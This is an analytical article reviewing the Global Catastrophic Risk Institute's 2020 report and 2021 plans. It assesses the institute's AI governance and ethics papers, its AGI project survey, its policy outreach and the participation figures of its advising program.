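# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's report on 2020 and its plans for 2021

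## What GCRI is and what its 2020 report says

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm civilization worldwide, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a disaster involving artificial intelligence (AI). The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small, nonpartisan think tank in the United States that studies these risks together and tries to get its findings to people in government and industry who can act on them. Late in 2020, GCRI (2020) posted a review of its year, its plans for 2021 and a request for donations.

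### Origins and subject

GCRI began as a conversation between Seth Baum and Tony Barrett at the 2010 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, as Baum recalls in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. They launched it in 2011 and still ran it in 2020, Baum as executive director and Barrett as director of research, with the political scientist Robert de Neufville as director of communications. GCRI is formally a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor by receiving donations for it and handling its administration. In GCRI's *2018 Annual Report*, Baum put the sponsor's fee at 6.5%.

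In the same report Baum listed seven topics: the aftermath of a global catastrophe, AI, nanotechnology, nuclear war, risk and decision analysis, strategies for reducing risk, and comparing risks with one another, which GCRI regards as its specialty. Asteroids show why such comparisons might matter. A nuclear explosive could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, but a program to keep such explosives ready could make nuclear war more likely, and someone who studies only asteroids may never consider that effect. Baum complained in 2018 that donors almost always earmark their money for a particular risk, and this has shaped what GCRI works on.

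The field has no settled definition of a global catastrophe. Baum (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can, that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm. This is close to what other writers call existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. COVID-19 may not meet that definition, since a pandemic can kill millions and still leave civilization intact. In 2020, GCRI described the pandemic as a global catastrophe "by some definitions".

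The literature on global catastrophic risk has grown considerably over the past two decades, according to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). One of GCRI's contributions, *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, addresses whether preventing extinction should take priority over preventing catastrophes that leave survivors. Baum led a group of 14 scholars on the paper, which won a publisher's award for outstanding papers in 2020 (*EA Organization Updates November 2020*, 2020).

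### The date and the title

The text of the post doesn't give its publication date, but it came out between the end of September and 27 November 2020. GCRI wrote that COVID-19 had killed more than a million people, a total the world reached at the end of September. *EA Updates for December 2020* (DavidNash, 2020), posted on 27 November, linked to GCRI's overview of 2020 and plans for 2021.

GCRI originally called the report "Summary of 2020-2021 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising" and later renamed it the *2020 Annual Report*. It did the same with the other reports in the series, which began in 2018. The report for 2021 also had the longer kind of title at first, so the renaming probably came after it was published. The old title describes the contents better, because the report is GCRI's assessment of its own year, written for prospective donors, and contains no outside evaluation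 or financial accounts.

### GCRI's account of 2020

The report begins with the pandemic. GCRI wrote that it had suffered less than many organizations because it had no office and its people already worked remotely. It also saw a rare opportunity, because the public was acutely aware of catastrophic risk. The report then reviews the year's research, outreach, community support and organization development.

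The report lists seven publications under its research heading. Three concern AI: a paper on using AI to help researchers work across disciplines, a paper on "medium-term" AI, and a review of a book by the sociologist Harry Collins.

Two are magazine essays about preparing for catastrophes. *The unthinkable is possible*, in *California Magazine*, begins by noting that infectious disease experts had long known a new coronavirus might jump from animals to people. GCRI argued that society was slow to respond anyway because decision-makers have too little incentive to prepare for a disaster that looks remote, and by the time the need is obvious it may be too late. The other essay, in *War on the Rocks*, is about the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government direct private industry in an emergency. GCRI argued that the Act's use in 2020 was improvised because administrations of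 both parties had failed to adapt it to the threats of this century. Neither essay depends on medical expertise, and the staff had said in GCRI's *May Newsletter* that they were not experts on pandemics.

The sixth publication, in *Acta Astronautica*, examines three links between violent conflict and defending Earth from asteroids and comets. Planetary defense can serve as a model for managing other global risks. Nuclear explosives are one way to deflect an incoming object. An object that hits Earth explodes, so a government could mistake the blast for an attack.

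The last is Baum's reply in *Futures* to Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, who had surveyed ten methods for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe. This probability is hard to estimate because the worst catastrophes have never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Baum argued that better estimates take more research effort, and that the effort is worthwhile only in some circumstances. Beard and colleagues published a rejoinder.

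Under outreach, GCRI listed three remote talks: one at an online conference on artificial general intelligence (AI able to think across many domains), one to Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and one to the Duke Center on Risk. It had also been in touch with the engineering association IEEE about a technical standard for AI governance, and with the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. GCRI called its policy outreach a success but named no decision or text that had changed as a result.

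For community support, GCRI ran its advising and collaboration program for a second year, with an open invitation to anyone who wants its advice or wants to work with it. Under organization development, GCRI reported one hire and more outside collaborators. It ends the report with a request for money, in which it puts its annual budget at about $300,000 and sets no fundraising target.

### Four plans for 2021

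GCRI expected the pandemic to disrupt much of 2021. It thought daily work would suffer, meetings and conferences would remain difficult, and a weak economy might hurt its finances. But public interest in catastrophic risk might stay high. It therefore set three guidelines. It would use concern about COVID-19 to promote work on other catastrophic risks, grow cautiously in case funding or working capacity fell, and look for ways to help people the pandemic had hurt, for instance by paying researchers who were struggling to find work.

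The gloomier part of the forecast was right. GCRI's *November Newsletter* (2021) describes how the Delta variant ended hopes of a smooth recovery. The hope about public interest is harder to judge. GCRI's first guideline depends on concern about one pandemic carrying over to nuclear war or AI, but GCRI offered no evidence that it does.

Four numbered plans follow, with a warning that the details depended heavily on funding.

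| Plan | What GCRI intended | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy outreach | Continue it, and fit some of the research to it | Whether outreach took place; its influence is much harder to trace |
| 2. Community building | Run at least one new advising round; explore ways to make the field more diverse | Whether the round took place; GCRI set no target for diversity |
| 3. Research | Do substantial work on AI, especially its ethics and governance; continue work on quantifying risks and on decisions under extreme uncertainty | The subjects of the publications; GCRI promised no number |
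| 4. Growth | Fund more outside collaborators; hire one or more of the best of them full time, if funding and talent allowed | Whether a collaborator became a full-time employee |

The advising round is the only firm commitment in these plans. The full-time hire is just as easy to verify, but it was conditional, so a year without a hire would not have broken the plan. GCRI could in principle fail to carry out the AI part of the research plan, though a handful of papers would satisfy it. A single meeting with an official would count as continuing policy outreach. A year later, in GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), Baum judged that the work had been largely consistent with these plans and took that as a sign of GCRI's ability to plan, but plans this loose are easy to follow.

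### Did remote work shield GCRI?

GCRI was remote by design before the pandemic. In 2018 Baum was already presenting the lack of a central office as an advantage in recruiting, because senior people are often settled somewhere and unwilling to move. The first advising program, in 2019, ran mostly on calls, and its main expense was a $150 subscription to an internet phone service. When lockdowns came, GCRI was already used to working remotely and had no office rent to pay.

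That applies more to research and internal work than to outreach. In GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), Baum listed talks at eight conferences and other events that year. Outreach also took staff to a United Nations conference on nuclear non-proliferation and to the Swedish government's residence in New York. The list for 2020 has three talks, all remote, and GCRI acknowledged that the pandemic had made in-person outreach difficult. The lists may be incomplete, but the size of the drop suggests that much of GCRI's outside contact had depended on travel. GCRI did adapt, and the 2021 list again has eight talks, all online.

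Although GCRI said that having no office protected it from the pandemic, its staff could still fall ill, have to look after children at home or find it hard to concentrate, and its plans for 2021 allowed for lost productivity of that sort. At the end of 2021, Baum wrote that GCRI had not been immune to the pandemic's harms.

Several similar organizations at universities spent less than planned in 2020, while GCRI's spending rose from about $250,000 to about $300,000. At first glance, this seems to support the remote model. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley spent about 20% less than planned because of the pandemic. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford spent £850,000 of a planned £1.4 million in the academic year 2019–20, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge spent £854,000 of an expected £1.1 million.

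These numbers measure different things, though. The university groups spent less than they had planned, while GCRI grew compared with the year before and had published no spending plan for 2020. Compared with the previous year, Oxford's spending rose by about 40% and Cambridge's by about 7%, and only Berkeley's fell. GCRI's 20% is between the Oxford and Cambridge figures. It also has a simpler explanation than remote work, since GCRI received $140,000 in new general-support grants during 2020, as well as money for AI projects from the donor Gordon Irlam. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley with no university behind it, spent more than it had planned because it paid for places outside the city where its researchers could live and work together, which is the opposite of the remote work in GCRI's account.

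GCRI avoided the costs of an idle office and a sudden move online, but the figures don't show that it did better in 2020 than organizations with offices.

### The 2019 plans and the 2020 record

GCRI had also made plans for 2020, before anyone could allow for a pandemic, and they give some idea of how closely its work follows its plans.

GCRI intended to publish faster. It had put out five publications in 2019, fewer than in earlier years, which Baum attributed to chance timing, a colleague's first year of full-time work, and a habit of writing slowly for the sake of quality that "may have been too cautious". In 2020 it put out seven. The increase looks larger if short pieces are set aside, because the 2020 list has four journal articles, while the 2019 list has one journal article and one book chapter, along with a book review, a brief professional article and an essay for the BBC. But Baum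 had also mentioned that many papers from 2019 were still in peer review, so some of the 2020 output may be older work, and the increase doesn't establish that anyone was writing faster.

GCRI also intended to run another advising round whatever its funding, and did. It wanted better project management, and hired a project manager.

GCRI had less to report on nuclear war. At the end of 2019, its leads for new funding were mainly in AI and nuclear weapons, and the nuclear leads were for analysis of the risk of war. The 2020 report mentions no nuclear grant and no new study of that risk; the asteroid paper comes closest. Nuclear war is also missing from the research plan for 2021. The funding was not guaranteed, and GCRI had said that its focus would depend on what money came in. Still, it had hoped to make progress on all seven of its topics, and its 2020 publications fall under only four,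 with nothing on nuclear war, nanotechnology or the aftermath of a catastrophe.

GCRI had said AI was the topic it would pursue with or without new funding. Irlam's money was for AI. The largest group of publications and both policy contacts that GCRI named also concerned AI.

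## AI research and policy outreach: plans and results

GCRI's plan for AI research in 2021 built on its three AI papers from 2020. One of those papers was meant to ease a dispute among people who study AI's effects on society.

### Medium-term AI

Some of these people focus on existing systems and on problems such as bias and privacy, while others focus on AGI, which humans might fail to control. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, called the two groups presentists and futurists, and suggested that both might care about the period in between. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, had already argued that this period gets too little attention. They described it as a time when AI could transform societies while remaining mostly under human control.

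Baum defined near-term AI as AI that already exists, or that developers are actively working on with a clear path to deployment. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI falls between the two. He defined near-term AI by feasibility because presentists tend to emphasize it, and long-term AI by capability because futurists tend to emphasize that. Baum acknowledged that mixing the two criteria has some odd results. If the US Air Force put a current algorithm into a B-52 bomber and kept it there until the 2050s, it would still count as near-term AI, while AGI would count as long-term AI even if someone built it soon.

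Baum's "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that there is an intermediate period in which AI matters to both presentists and futurists. For example, presentists already worry that autonomous weapons can't tell soldiers from civilians, a problem medium-term AI might solve. Futurists have reason to care about these weapons because competition over them could feed an arms race toward AGI. But the middle period could also be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too unimportant to interest futurists. Baum thought common ground was more likely if today's techniques and social problems persist until AGI arrives.

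Baum looked for it in four areas. Governance institutions gave the strongest support, because bodies that governments set up now may still exist when AGI arrives. He pointed to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members reflect the outcome of the Second World War, and to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. Both still exist, though, and a sample that included defunct institutions would be less encouraging.

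Baum was less sure about cooperation among AI developers. Governments are unlikely to give up enough sovereignty for a strong global regulator, and access to software is hard to restrict. Chip manufacturers could in principle insist on cooperation, but most of the benefit would go to others. Baum was more hopeful about militaries than many people in AI are. Militaries dislike unreliable weapons and could argue for caution, at least in peacetime.

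The fourth area was corporate development. Baum asked whether research toward AGI would be profitable before AGI was built, which would give companies a financial reason to continue even if doing so was against the public interest. He left the question open in 2020. Companies that aim to build AGI now sell general-purpose models to a very large number of customers, so the incentive he described exists.

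The paper has two large gaps. Baum considered what presentists and futurists ought to think, given their values, but left it to others to ask them what they actually think. He also wrote almost nothing about medium-term AI techniques, because computer science is outside his expertise, although his hypothesis depends partly on whether those techniques change.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, divided the subject differently. They separated a technology's capabilities from the timing of its effects, since an AI system in use today could affect society far into the future. Baum recognized this possibility but chose to compare each period's AI by its effects on society during that period, which leaves out later effects. Papers from outside GCRI, including *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), have nevertheless used his definitions.

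The second AI paper of 2020, on AI as an aid to interdisciplinary research, gives the example of an existing neural network that recommends literature on catastrophic risk.

The third is Baum's review of *Artifictional Intelligence*, in which Harry Collins argued that AI that learns from data could not reach human-level language without a new approach. Later language models are strong evidence against this, because they learn mainly from enormous collections of text and can converse and write fluently on almost any subject. A defender of Collins could reply that developers also train them on human feedback, and that this is the new approach he said was needed.

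### The nine publications of 2021

GCRI reported nine publications for 2021, all about AI and all with more than one author. Five are full journal articles, and the others are a technical report, a conference paper, a short journal comment and a forum post.

Four of the nine deal mainly with governance. *AI certification* covers seven existing or proposed schemes for certifying that an AI system or its developers meet some standard. *Corporate governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest* describes how workers, investors, journalists, governments and others inside and outside a company can influence it. The forum post, *The case for long-term corporate governance of AI*, makes a similar argument to readers concerned with the distant future. *Collective action on artificial intelligence* applies social science research on cooperation to races between AI developers.

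Three more are about ethics: the paper on nonhumans discussed below, *Artificial intelligence needs environmental ethics*, and *The ethics of sustainability for artificial intelligence*. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, led by Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, examines dangers such as a cyberattack on farms that rely on AI. The ninth publication is a survey of AGI projects.

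### Counting AGI projects

In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to identify every project working to build AGI. Baum had done a similar survey in 2017. The 2020 team searched the web, academic literature, the company database Crunchbase and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a project as active in 2020 if there was public evidence of activity from 2018 to 2020, even if it had since closed.

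They then classified each project by its type of institution, country, size, military connections, stated goals, attention to safety and whether it published its code. A company counted as seeking profit only if it said so, and few did. Any military funding counted as a military connection, even for basic research with no clear military use.

The team found 72 active projects in 37 countries, compared with 45 projects in 30 countries in the 2017 survey. Most of the difference comes from a more thorough search. When the team recounted 2017 with the new information, they got 70 projects in 36 countries. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had stopped. Another 15 projects were new. Of the 39 projects missing from the earlier survey, the team found 26 through methods that Baum hadn't used in 2017. Without those methods, the 2020 total would have been 46, one more than the original 2017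 count.

GCRI's annual report for 2021 is unclear on this point. It describes "a shift in trends" toward smaller, more geographically diverse and more corporate projects. Those are differences between the two surveys, but Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the field itself had changed little. Somewhat more projects were corporate or had humanitarian goals, and somewhat fewer were in universities, in the United States or connected to the military.

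About half of the 72 projects were in private companies. Almost half were in the United States, and five were in China. Only nine had identifiable military connections, and the team found no sign of a government pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Most projects were not active on safety, and academic projects had done particularly little. The team saw some hope for cooperation because many projects shared staff or parent organizations and most stated similar goals.

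A count like this gives a one-person project on GitHub the same weight as OpenAI. The four largest projects were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain research projects in Switzerland. The largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, and the team suggested that policymakers might do better to focus on the large ones. That advice has held up, since OpenAI and DeepMind went on to build some of the most capable AI systems.

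The team excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data, unless the project said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to examine one by one. This exclusion looks weaker now because today's most capable general systems came out of deep learning, and a group could have contributed a great deal to them without claiming to work on AGI.

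### Moral consideration of nonhumans

In *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), GCRI ethicist Andrea Owe and Baum used the 2017 survey of AGI projects. They examined how often people working on AI ethics value nonhumans, including animals, ecosystems and AI systems themselves, for their own sake rather than for what they do for humans.

| What Owe and Baum examined | Total | No attention to nonhumans |
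|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 |
| AGI projects in the 2017 survey | 45 | 40 |
| Chapters in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 |
| Chapters in the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 13 |

In the two books, the chapters that gave nonhumans dedicated attention were all about the moral status of AI, so none gave it to animals or the natural environment. These counts mostly measure how often texts fail to mention nonhumans, and someone who writes a short list of principles about privacy and fairness may care about animals without mentioning them. Owe and Baum treat such neglect as a failure of moral consideration too, because developers who never think about nonhumans could harm them unintentionally.

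Owe (2021), in a summary with the same title, set out the argument for changing this. Humans are animals and part of nature. Much of what people value in humans for its own sake, such as life and welfare, also exists in other species, and it would be an unfair bias to value it only in humans. Other things worth valuing, such as biodiversity, aren't specific to humans. Restricting moral consideration to humans requires rejecting all of these arguments, which Owe and Baum consider untenable.

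The appeal to consistency is strongest for animals that can suffer. It is weaker for ecosystems, which have no welfare in the ordinary sense, so the case for them depends more on the separate claim about biodiversity. Owe and Baum also leave open how much weight nonhumans should get relative to humans. This makes their conclusion easier to accept, but it gives little guidance when the interests of humans and nonhumans conflict, for example over how much energy a useful AI system may consume.

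Owe made five suggestions. Researchers should study how to balance human and nonhuman interests, and statements of principles should recognize the intrinsic value of nonhumans. Developers should consider projects that help nonhumans, such as conservation programs, and account for unintended harm from energy and material use. Finally, researchers should work out how to build nonhuman interests into AI design. This last point matters most for AGI. Owe warned that even a very well-designed AGI could be catastrophic for some nonhumans if its purpose was to advance human interests.

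### How much of the research plan GCRI carried out

GCRI carried out the AI part of its plan. Seven of the nine publications are clearly about ethics or governance, and the list is longer than the previous year's. The survey may not count as 2021 work, because GCRI dated it 2020 and collected most of the data between June and September of that year.

GCRI had also planned work on quantifying risks, comparing them and making decisions under extreme uncertainty, but none of the nine publications is mainly about these topics. GCRI attributed the concentration on AI to Irlam's funding.

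GCRI's work outside AI resumed a year later than planned, although some of it may have been under way earlier, since journal papers take time. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists a paper on six natural risks, including volcanic eruptions and asteroids, which concludes that earlier theoretical research had understated the danger. Another paper compares China and Western Australia to examine whether places that kept COVID-19 out could serve as refuges in a worse pandemic. The two are very different, but both have a centralized government and can isolate themselves. The report also lists a BBC Future article on how to estimate the risk of nuclear war.

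GCRI's AI work can be checked in more detail because its *Summary of January-July 2020 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2020) lists eight projects then in progress and the number of people who had expressed interest in each. Four of the projects match titles of papers listed on GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

| Project in mid-2020 | People interested | Matching publication |
|---|---|---|
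| Corporate governance | 19 | *Corporate governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest* |
| AGI survey | 14 | The 2020 survey |
| International institutions | 14 | None evident |
| National security | 10 | None evident |
| Safety transfer | 8 | None evident |
| Collective action | 5 | *Collective action on artificial intelligence* |
| Ethics | 5 | The paper on nonhumans, among others |
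| Expert judgment | 5 | None evident |

The list covers papers up to about the start of 2025, so delay alone is unlikely to explain all four gaps. GCRI may have used some of the work in papers with other titles or in private advice. Still, two of the missing subjects, international institutions and national security, are the closest to governments, which GCRI was trying to influence.

### Advice to government and standards bodies

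In 2020, GCRI contacted the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up to advise on AI and defense. The Commission issued its final report in March 2021. GCRI did not describe its advice in its annual reports for 2020 and 2021, so there is no way to trace any of the Commission's recommendations to GCRI.

The work with IEEE lasted longer. Baum and Owe joined the expert group writing IEEE's P2863 standard, which recommends how organizations should govern their use of AI. They wanted the standard to address catastrophic risks and nonhumans, which they also researched. They were still members at the end of 2022, and GCRI expected the work to continue in 2023. As members, they could influence the text, but GCRI hadn't identified any passage as theirs.

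The most promising effort involved the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that was developing a framework to help organizations manage AI risks. Tony Barrett began contacting NIST for GCRI in early 2021, with money from Irlam. The work went well enough to attract more funding, and he continued it through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. By 2022, GCRI described its role as supporting an effort by several organizations, which Barrett led in his Berkeley positions.

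NIST released the first version of the framework in January 2023. It advises organizations to safely stop developing or using an AI system when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. Barrett wanted this kind of content, but NIST consulted many people and organizations, and the wording alone is not enough to tell who persuaded it. GCRI can reasonably take credit for starting Barrett's work, but much of the credit for what followed belongs to the Berkeley organizations.

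GCRI had also planned to turn concern about COVID-19 into action on other catastrophic risks, but there is almost no record that it did. None of the outreach or talks in its 2021 report was about the pandemic. The paper on refuges draws lessons from COVID-19 for other catastrophes, but it is research rather than outreach, and it came out in 2022. GCRI began to address the public more that year, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the risk of nuclear war. It may have had private conversations about the pandemic that do not appear in its reports.

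### When to discuss AGI with policymakers

As GCRI did more policy outreach, it had to decide whether to bring up AGI. Telling officials about the risks could lead them to act, but it could also convince them that AGI is powerful and worth building, perhaps without adequate safety standards. This is especially difficult with governments because they both regulate and develop AI.

The 2020 survey shows why GCRI might have hesitated to give a warning. If no government was yet pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, a warning could give one the idea. But the subject was already public. Baum's paper on medium-term AI cites a report on AGI that the US Department of Defense had requested, and anyone could read GCRI's survey online.

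In 2021, GCRI interviewed knowledgeable people about the question. It found that the answer depends on how AGI is likely to develop and how governments generally behave, both of which are disputed. GCRI said it had published nothing because it had not adequately resolved the issue. It planned to try again in 2022, but its report for that year contains no result. GCRI did other outreach despite this uncertainty, since IEEE and NIST could address catastrophic risks without taking a position on AGI.

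### Outside opinions

Riedel and Deibel counted citations to AI safety research from 2016 to 2020 and ranked GCRI second among organizations for "meta" work, which covers subjects such as strategy and governance rather than technical research. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk came third with a budget more than three times as large. Both organizations also work on other risks, so their budgets are only a rough guide to what each spent on AI. The ranking is good evidence that other researchers use GCRI's work, but it covers the years before the 2021 plan.

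A reviewer who assesses AI safety organizations each year for donors summarized four of GCRI's 2020 papers, mostly without judging their quality. The reviewer praised the history in the asteroid paper and labeled the paper on medium-term AI as near-term work. The labels were informal, but this one is weak evidence against Baum's hypothesis, because the reviewer focused mainly on AI's long-term risks and so belonged to one of the groups Baum hoped to bring together.

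The most direct challenge came in December 2021, when Baum answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant doubted that AI ethics was worth much effort yet. The participant argued that people would develop powerful AI first and then decide what to do with it, and would probably make better decisions at that point. Because most of what matters morally would happen after powerful AI arrived, the participant thought it made sense to wait.

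Baum replied that if people wait, it could be too late. Humanity gets a long period to reflect after building such AI in only some scenarios, and even then the outcome could depend on how people set things up at the start. He said ethics also matters for less advanced AI, for instance in military and environmental uses.

Which side is right depends on whether people could still correct an early mistake. A developer who forgot to include animals in the first AGI's goals might be able to add them later, perhaps with better advice than anyone can give today, but if those goals were hard to change, the omission could become permanent. Baum didn't estimate how likely that is. Someone who thinks it reasonably likely has good reason to want at least some of this research done in advance.

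## The advising and collaboration program

In 2021, GCRI ran another round of its advising and collaboration program, which was its only firm commitment for the year. The round was the largest up to then. It is harder to establish how much the program helped its participants or GCRI's own research.

### How it works

GCRI starts each round with an open call on its website, which it has also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone interested in global catastrophic risk can reply, including students and people GCRI already knows. In the 2021 call, GCRI asked people to send a short email describing their background and interests, where they lived, and what they hoped to get out of the exchange, along with a CV or a link to a professional website.

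GCRI's staff then speak to as many of these people as they can by phone or video. Many want to know how to get into the field, particularly AI policy. Baum wrote up the most common advice, and in 2022 GCRI encouraged newcomers to read it. Staff also introduce participants to each other and to people elsewhere who might help them.

For some people, that is all the program involves. Others join a research project, and some become co-authors. GCRI has a little money for people who work on its projects, but in 2020 it couldn't pay everyone, and some volunteered.

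GCRI started the program in May 2019 and called it "a bit of an experiment" because it didn't know how many people would be interested. De Neufville explained in *GCRI Call for Advisees and Collaborators* that this first call offered no money for collaborators and slightly favored people in the Americas for logistical reasons. When a forum user asked what GCRI hoped to achieve, de Neufville said it wanted to encourage talented people to make careers in the field and to get to know people who wanted to join it.

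Apart from staff time, the program costs little. The main expense in 2019 was the $150 phone subscription. Staff held 40 individual sessions, three group advising sessions and five group calls on particular themes that year, and 99 individual calls in 2021. If each of the 2021 calls took an hour including preparation, they took about two and a half weeks of full-time work, not counting time spent supervising the people who joined projects.

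### Participation from 2019 to 2024

All the figures below are GCRI's own. The 2019 figures come from its annual report and the 2020 figures from its mid-year summary. The rest come from GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021) and *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022), a similar GCRI post (2023), and Baum's *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2024).

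| Year | Inquiries | People spoken with | Individual calls | Introductions | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | More than 50, including group sessions | 40 | 27 | – |
| 2020 (January to July) | 60 | 36, plus 9 at a conference | 41 | 13 | Over 17 |
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 99 | 44 | Over 24 |
| 2022 | 73 | 48 | 54 | 22 | Over 26 |
| 2023 | 50 | 43 | 44 | 54 | 15 |
| 2024 | 28 | 23 | At least 23 | 16 | 13 |

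The 50 inquiries for 2023 include six from people who contacted GCRI separately from the call. Some people took part in more than one year, so adding the yearly totals would overcount how many people the program has reached. Dakota Norris, a master's student in Canada, for example, took part in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

Inquiries fell by about 70% between 2021 and 2024, but that overstates the loss of interest, because GCRI counted replies over nearly 25 weeks in 2021 and only seven weeks in 2024. In both years it received about four a week. The weekly rate probably makes interest in 2024 look somewhat stronger than it was, since people are most likely to reply soon after a call goes out. Still, the shorter period could account for much of the fall.

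### Conflicting counts

In its 2020 report, GCRI said it had spoken with 50 people that year. A year later, it said it had spoken with 81 people in 2021, over twice as many as in any previous year. The two statements can't both be true if GCRI counted the same way each time, because 81 is less than twice 50.

The second statement holds for 2020 if it counts only people who answered the open call. GCRI spoke with 36 of them between January and July, and 81 is 2.25 times that. Adding the nine people it met through EAGx Virtual, an online effective altruism conference, makes 45, which is already too many for the statement to hold. GCRI was aware of the distinction, since in October 2020 it edited its mid-year summary to clarify that the 36 had responded to the call.

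The comparison with 2019 depends just as much on the counting method. GCRI interacted with more than 50 people that year, but some of them may have attended only group sessions. If the 40 individual sessions were with no more than 40 people, 81 is just over double that number. GCRI's claim therefore probably holds on a narrow count, but on a broad count the increase over 2020 was about 60%, which still makes 2021 the largest round up to then.

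GCRI also said that the 96 inquiries in 2021 were 25% more than in any previous year. An earlier year must therefore have had about 77, more than the 60 GCRI received in the first part of 2020, and that year was most likely 2019. If so, participation dipped in 2020, when GCRI invited people to work on selected AI projects, and part of the growth in 2021 came from reopening the program to every kind of catastrophic risk.

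GCRI probably did not hold a second round in 2020, although it said in its mid-year summary that it expected to hold one later that year. Its total of 50 people is five more than the 45 it had spoken with by July, but those five could have contacted GCRI outside a formal round. The 2020 report mentions only "a new round". GCRI described the 2021 program as the third it had hosted, and a second round in 2020 would have made it the fourth. GCRI's "get involved" page has one call and one summary for 2020, and its posts from January 2020 to the *June Newsletter* (2022) include no other call for that year.

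On 9 June 2020, GCRI stopped taking new participants and said it would include anyone who wrote after that in its next program. The next open call came eleven months later, so some people probably had a long wait.

GCRI said in its annual report that it had spoken with 54 respondents in 2022, but its program summary lists 48 people and 54 calls. The annual report probably gives the number of calls by mistake.

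### The 2021 round and the diversity aim

GCRI had also planned to keep the program aligned with its research and outreach, and it did so in the 2021 call, which listed nine projects. Each project attracted at least two people. Several other organizations helped circulate the call, including the career advice group 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute. GCRI spoke with 84% of the people who wrote to it, up from 60% in the first half of 2020.

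The aim of improving the field's demographic diversity is much harder to assess. GCRI encouraged people from underrepresented groups to apply in 2021, but it had done the same in 2019. It also took the more practical step of working with WANBAM, a mentoring program for women and non-binary people. WANBAM helped circulate the call, and GCRI's project manager, McKenna Fitzgerald, was one of its mentors.

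GCRI's summary of the 2021 round covers participants' countries, career stages and professional backgrounds, but has no figures on gender, race or ethnicity. Respondents came from over 24 countries, but most lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so at most 47 of the 96 lived elsewhere. By 2024 the two countries' share had fallen to 13 out of 28, though with so few people, a few different replies would have changed the result.

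Diversity remained a goal for GCRI, and its *August 2023 Newsletter* (2023) lists diversity and inclusion as one of five themes for that year's program. To show progress, GCRI would have needed to record who took part and compare them with the field as a whole.

### Fellows and conference presentations

The 2021 round also led GCRI to create an unplanned fellowship, because so many people had made useful contributions that year. GCRI (2021) named 12 fellows from seven countries, ranging from undergraduates to senior professionals. Ten of the 12 had taken part in the program, eight in 2021 and two in earlier years.

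GCRI awards the fellowship, without applications, to people who have already worked with it during the year, so the number of fellows roughly measures how many strong collaborations GCRI had. The eight fellows from the 2021 program are about a tenth of the people GCRI spoke with in that round, though other participants may have collaborated without becoming fellows.

The fellowship was smaller in later years. In 2022 there were four fellows, including one from that year's program and one from the year before. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) mentions three, whose work included a project on catastrophic risk in Africa.

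Four participants in the 2021 program were also due to present research with GCRI at that year's meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. None had been to one of the society's meetings before. This was an opportunity for people early in their careers, and GCRI could offer it because Baum had been attending the meetings for years. A conference poster is a modest research result, though, since it is often an early version of work that may not become a paper.

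### What happened to participants

Six testimonials that GCRI published in 2021 are the best evidence of what people got out of the program. Courtney Tee had recently finished a graduate degree and didn't know how to start a career in catastrophic risk. A year after a first call with GCRI, Tee had a job at a peacemaking organization and gave much of the credit to contacts made through GCRI. Manon Gouiran, a research intern in Switzerland, wanted help choosing a career. Baum advised Gouiran on whether to do a PhD and made introductions to other people when he couldn't answer a question.

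Other testimonials describe research training. Aaron Martin, a sociology student at Rutgers University, joined a paper on US policy toward asteroids and other near-Earth objects. Allan Suresh, an undergraduate in India, had been looking for an internship. GCRI didn't offer one, so Suresh commented on a nearly finished paper about getting AI projects to adopt safety techniques, then joined a project on machine ethics. Suresh had been unsure about working on AI safety and found the experience encouraging.

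These testimonials are specific enough to be believable, but they are unlikely to be typical. GCRI chose which ones to publish, and four of the six writers described joint work that they were preparing to present. Those four are probably the conference presenters, who made up only about 5% of the people GCRI spoke with. Someone who had a single unhelpful call would have had little reason to write a testimonial.

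The testimonials were also written soon after the work they describe, when several of the projects were unfinished. Such projects can stall. The safety paper in Suresh's testimonial was mostly complete in 2021, but no paper with a matching title appears in GCRI's later list of AI publications.

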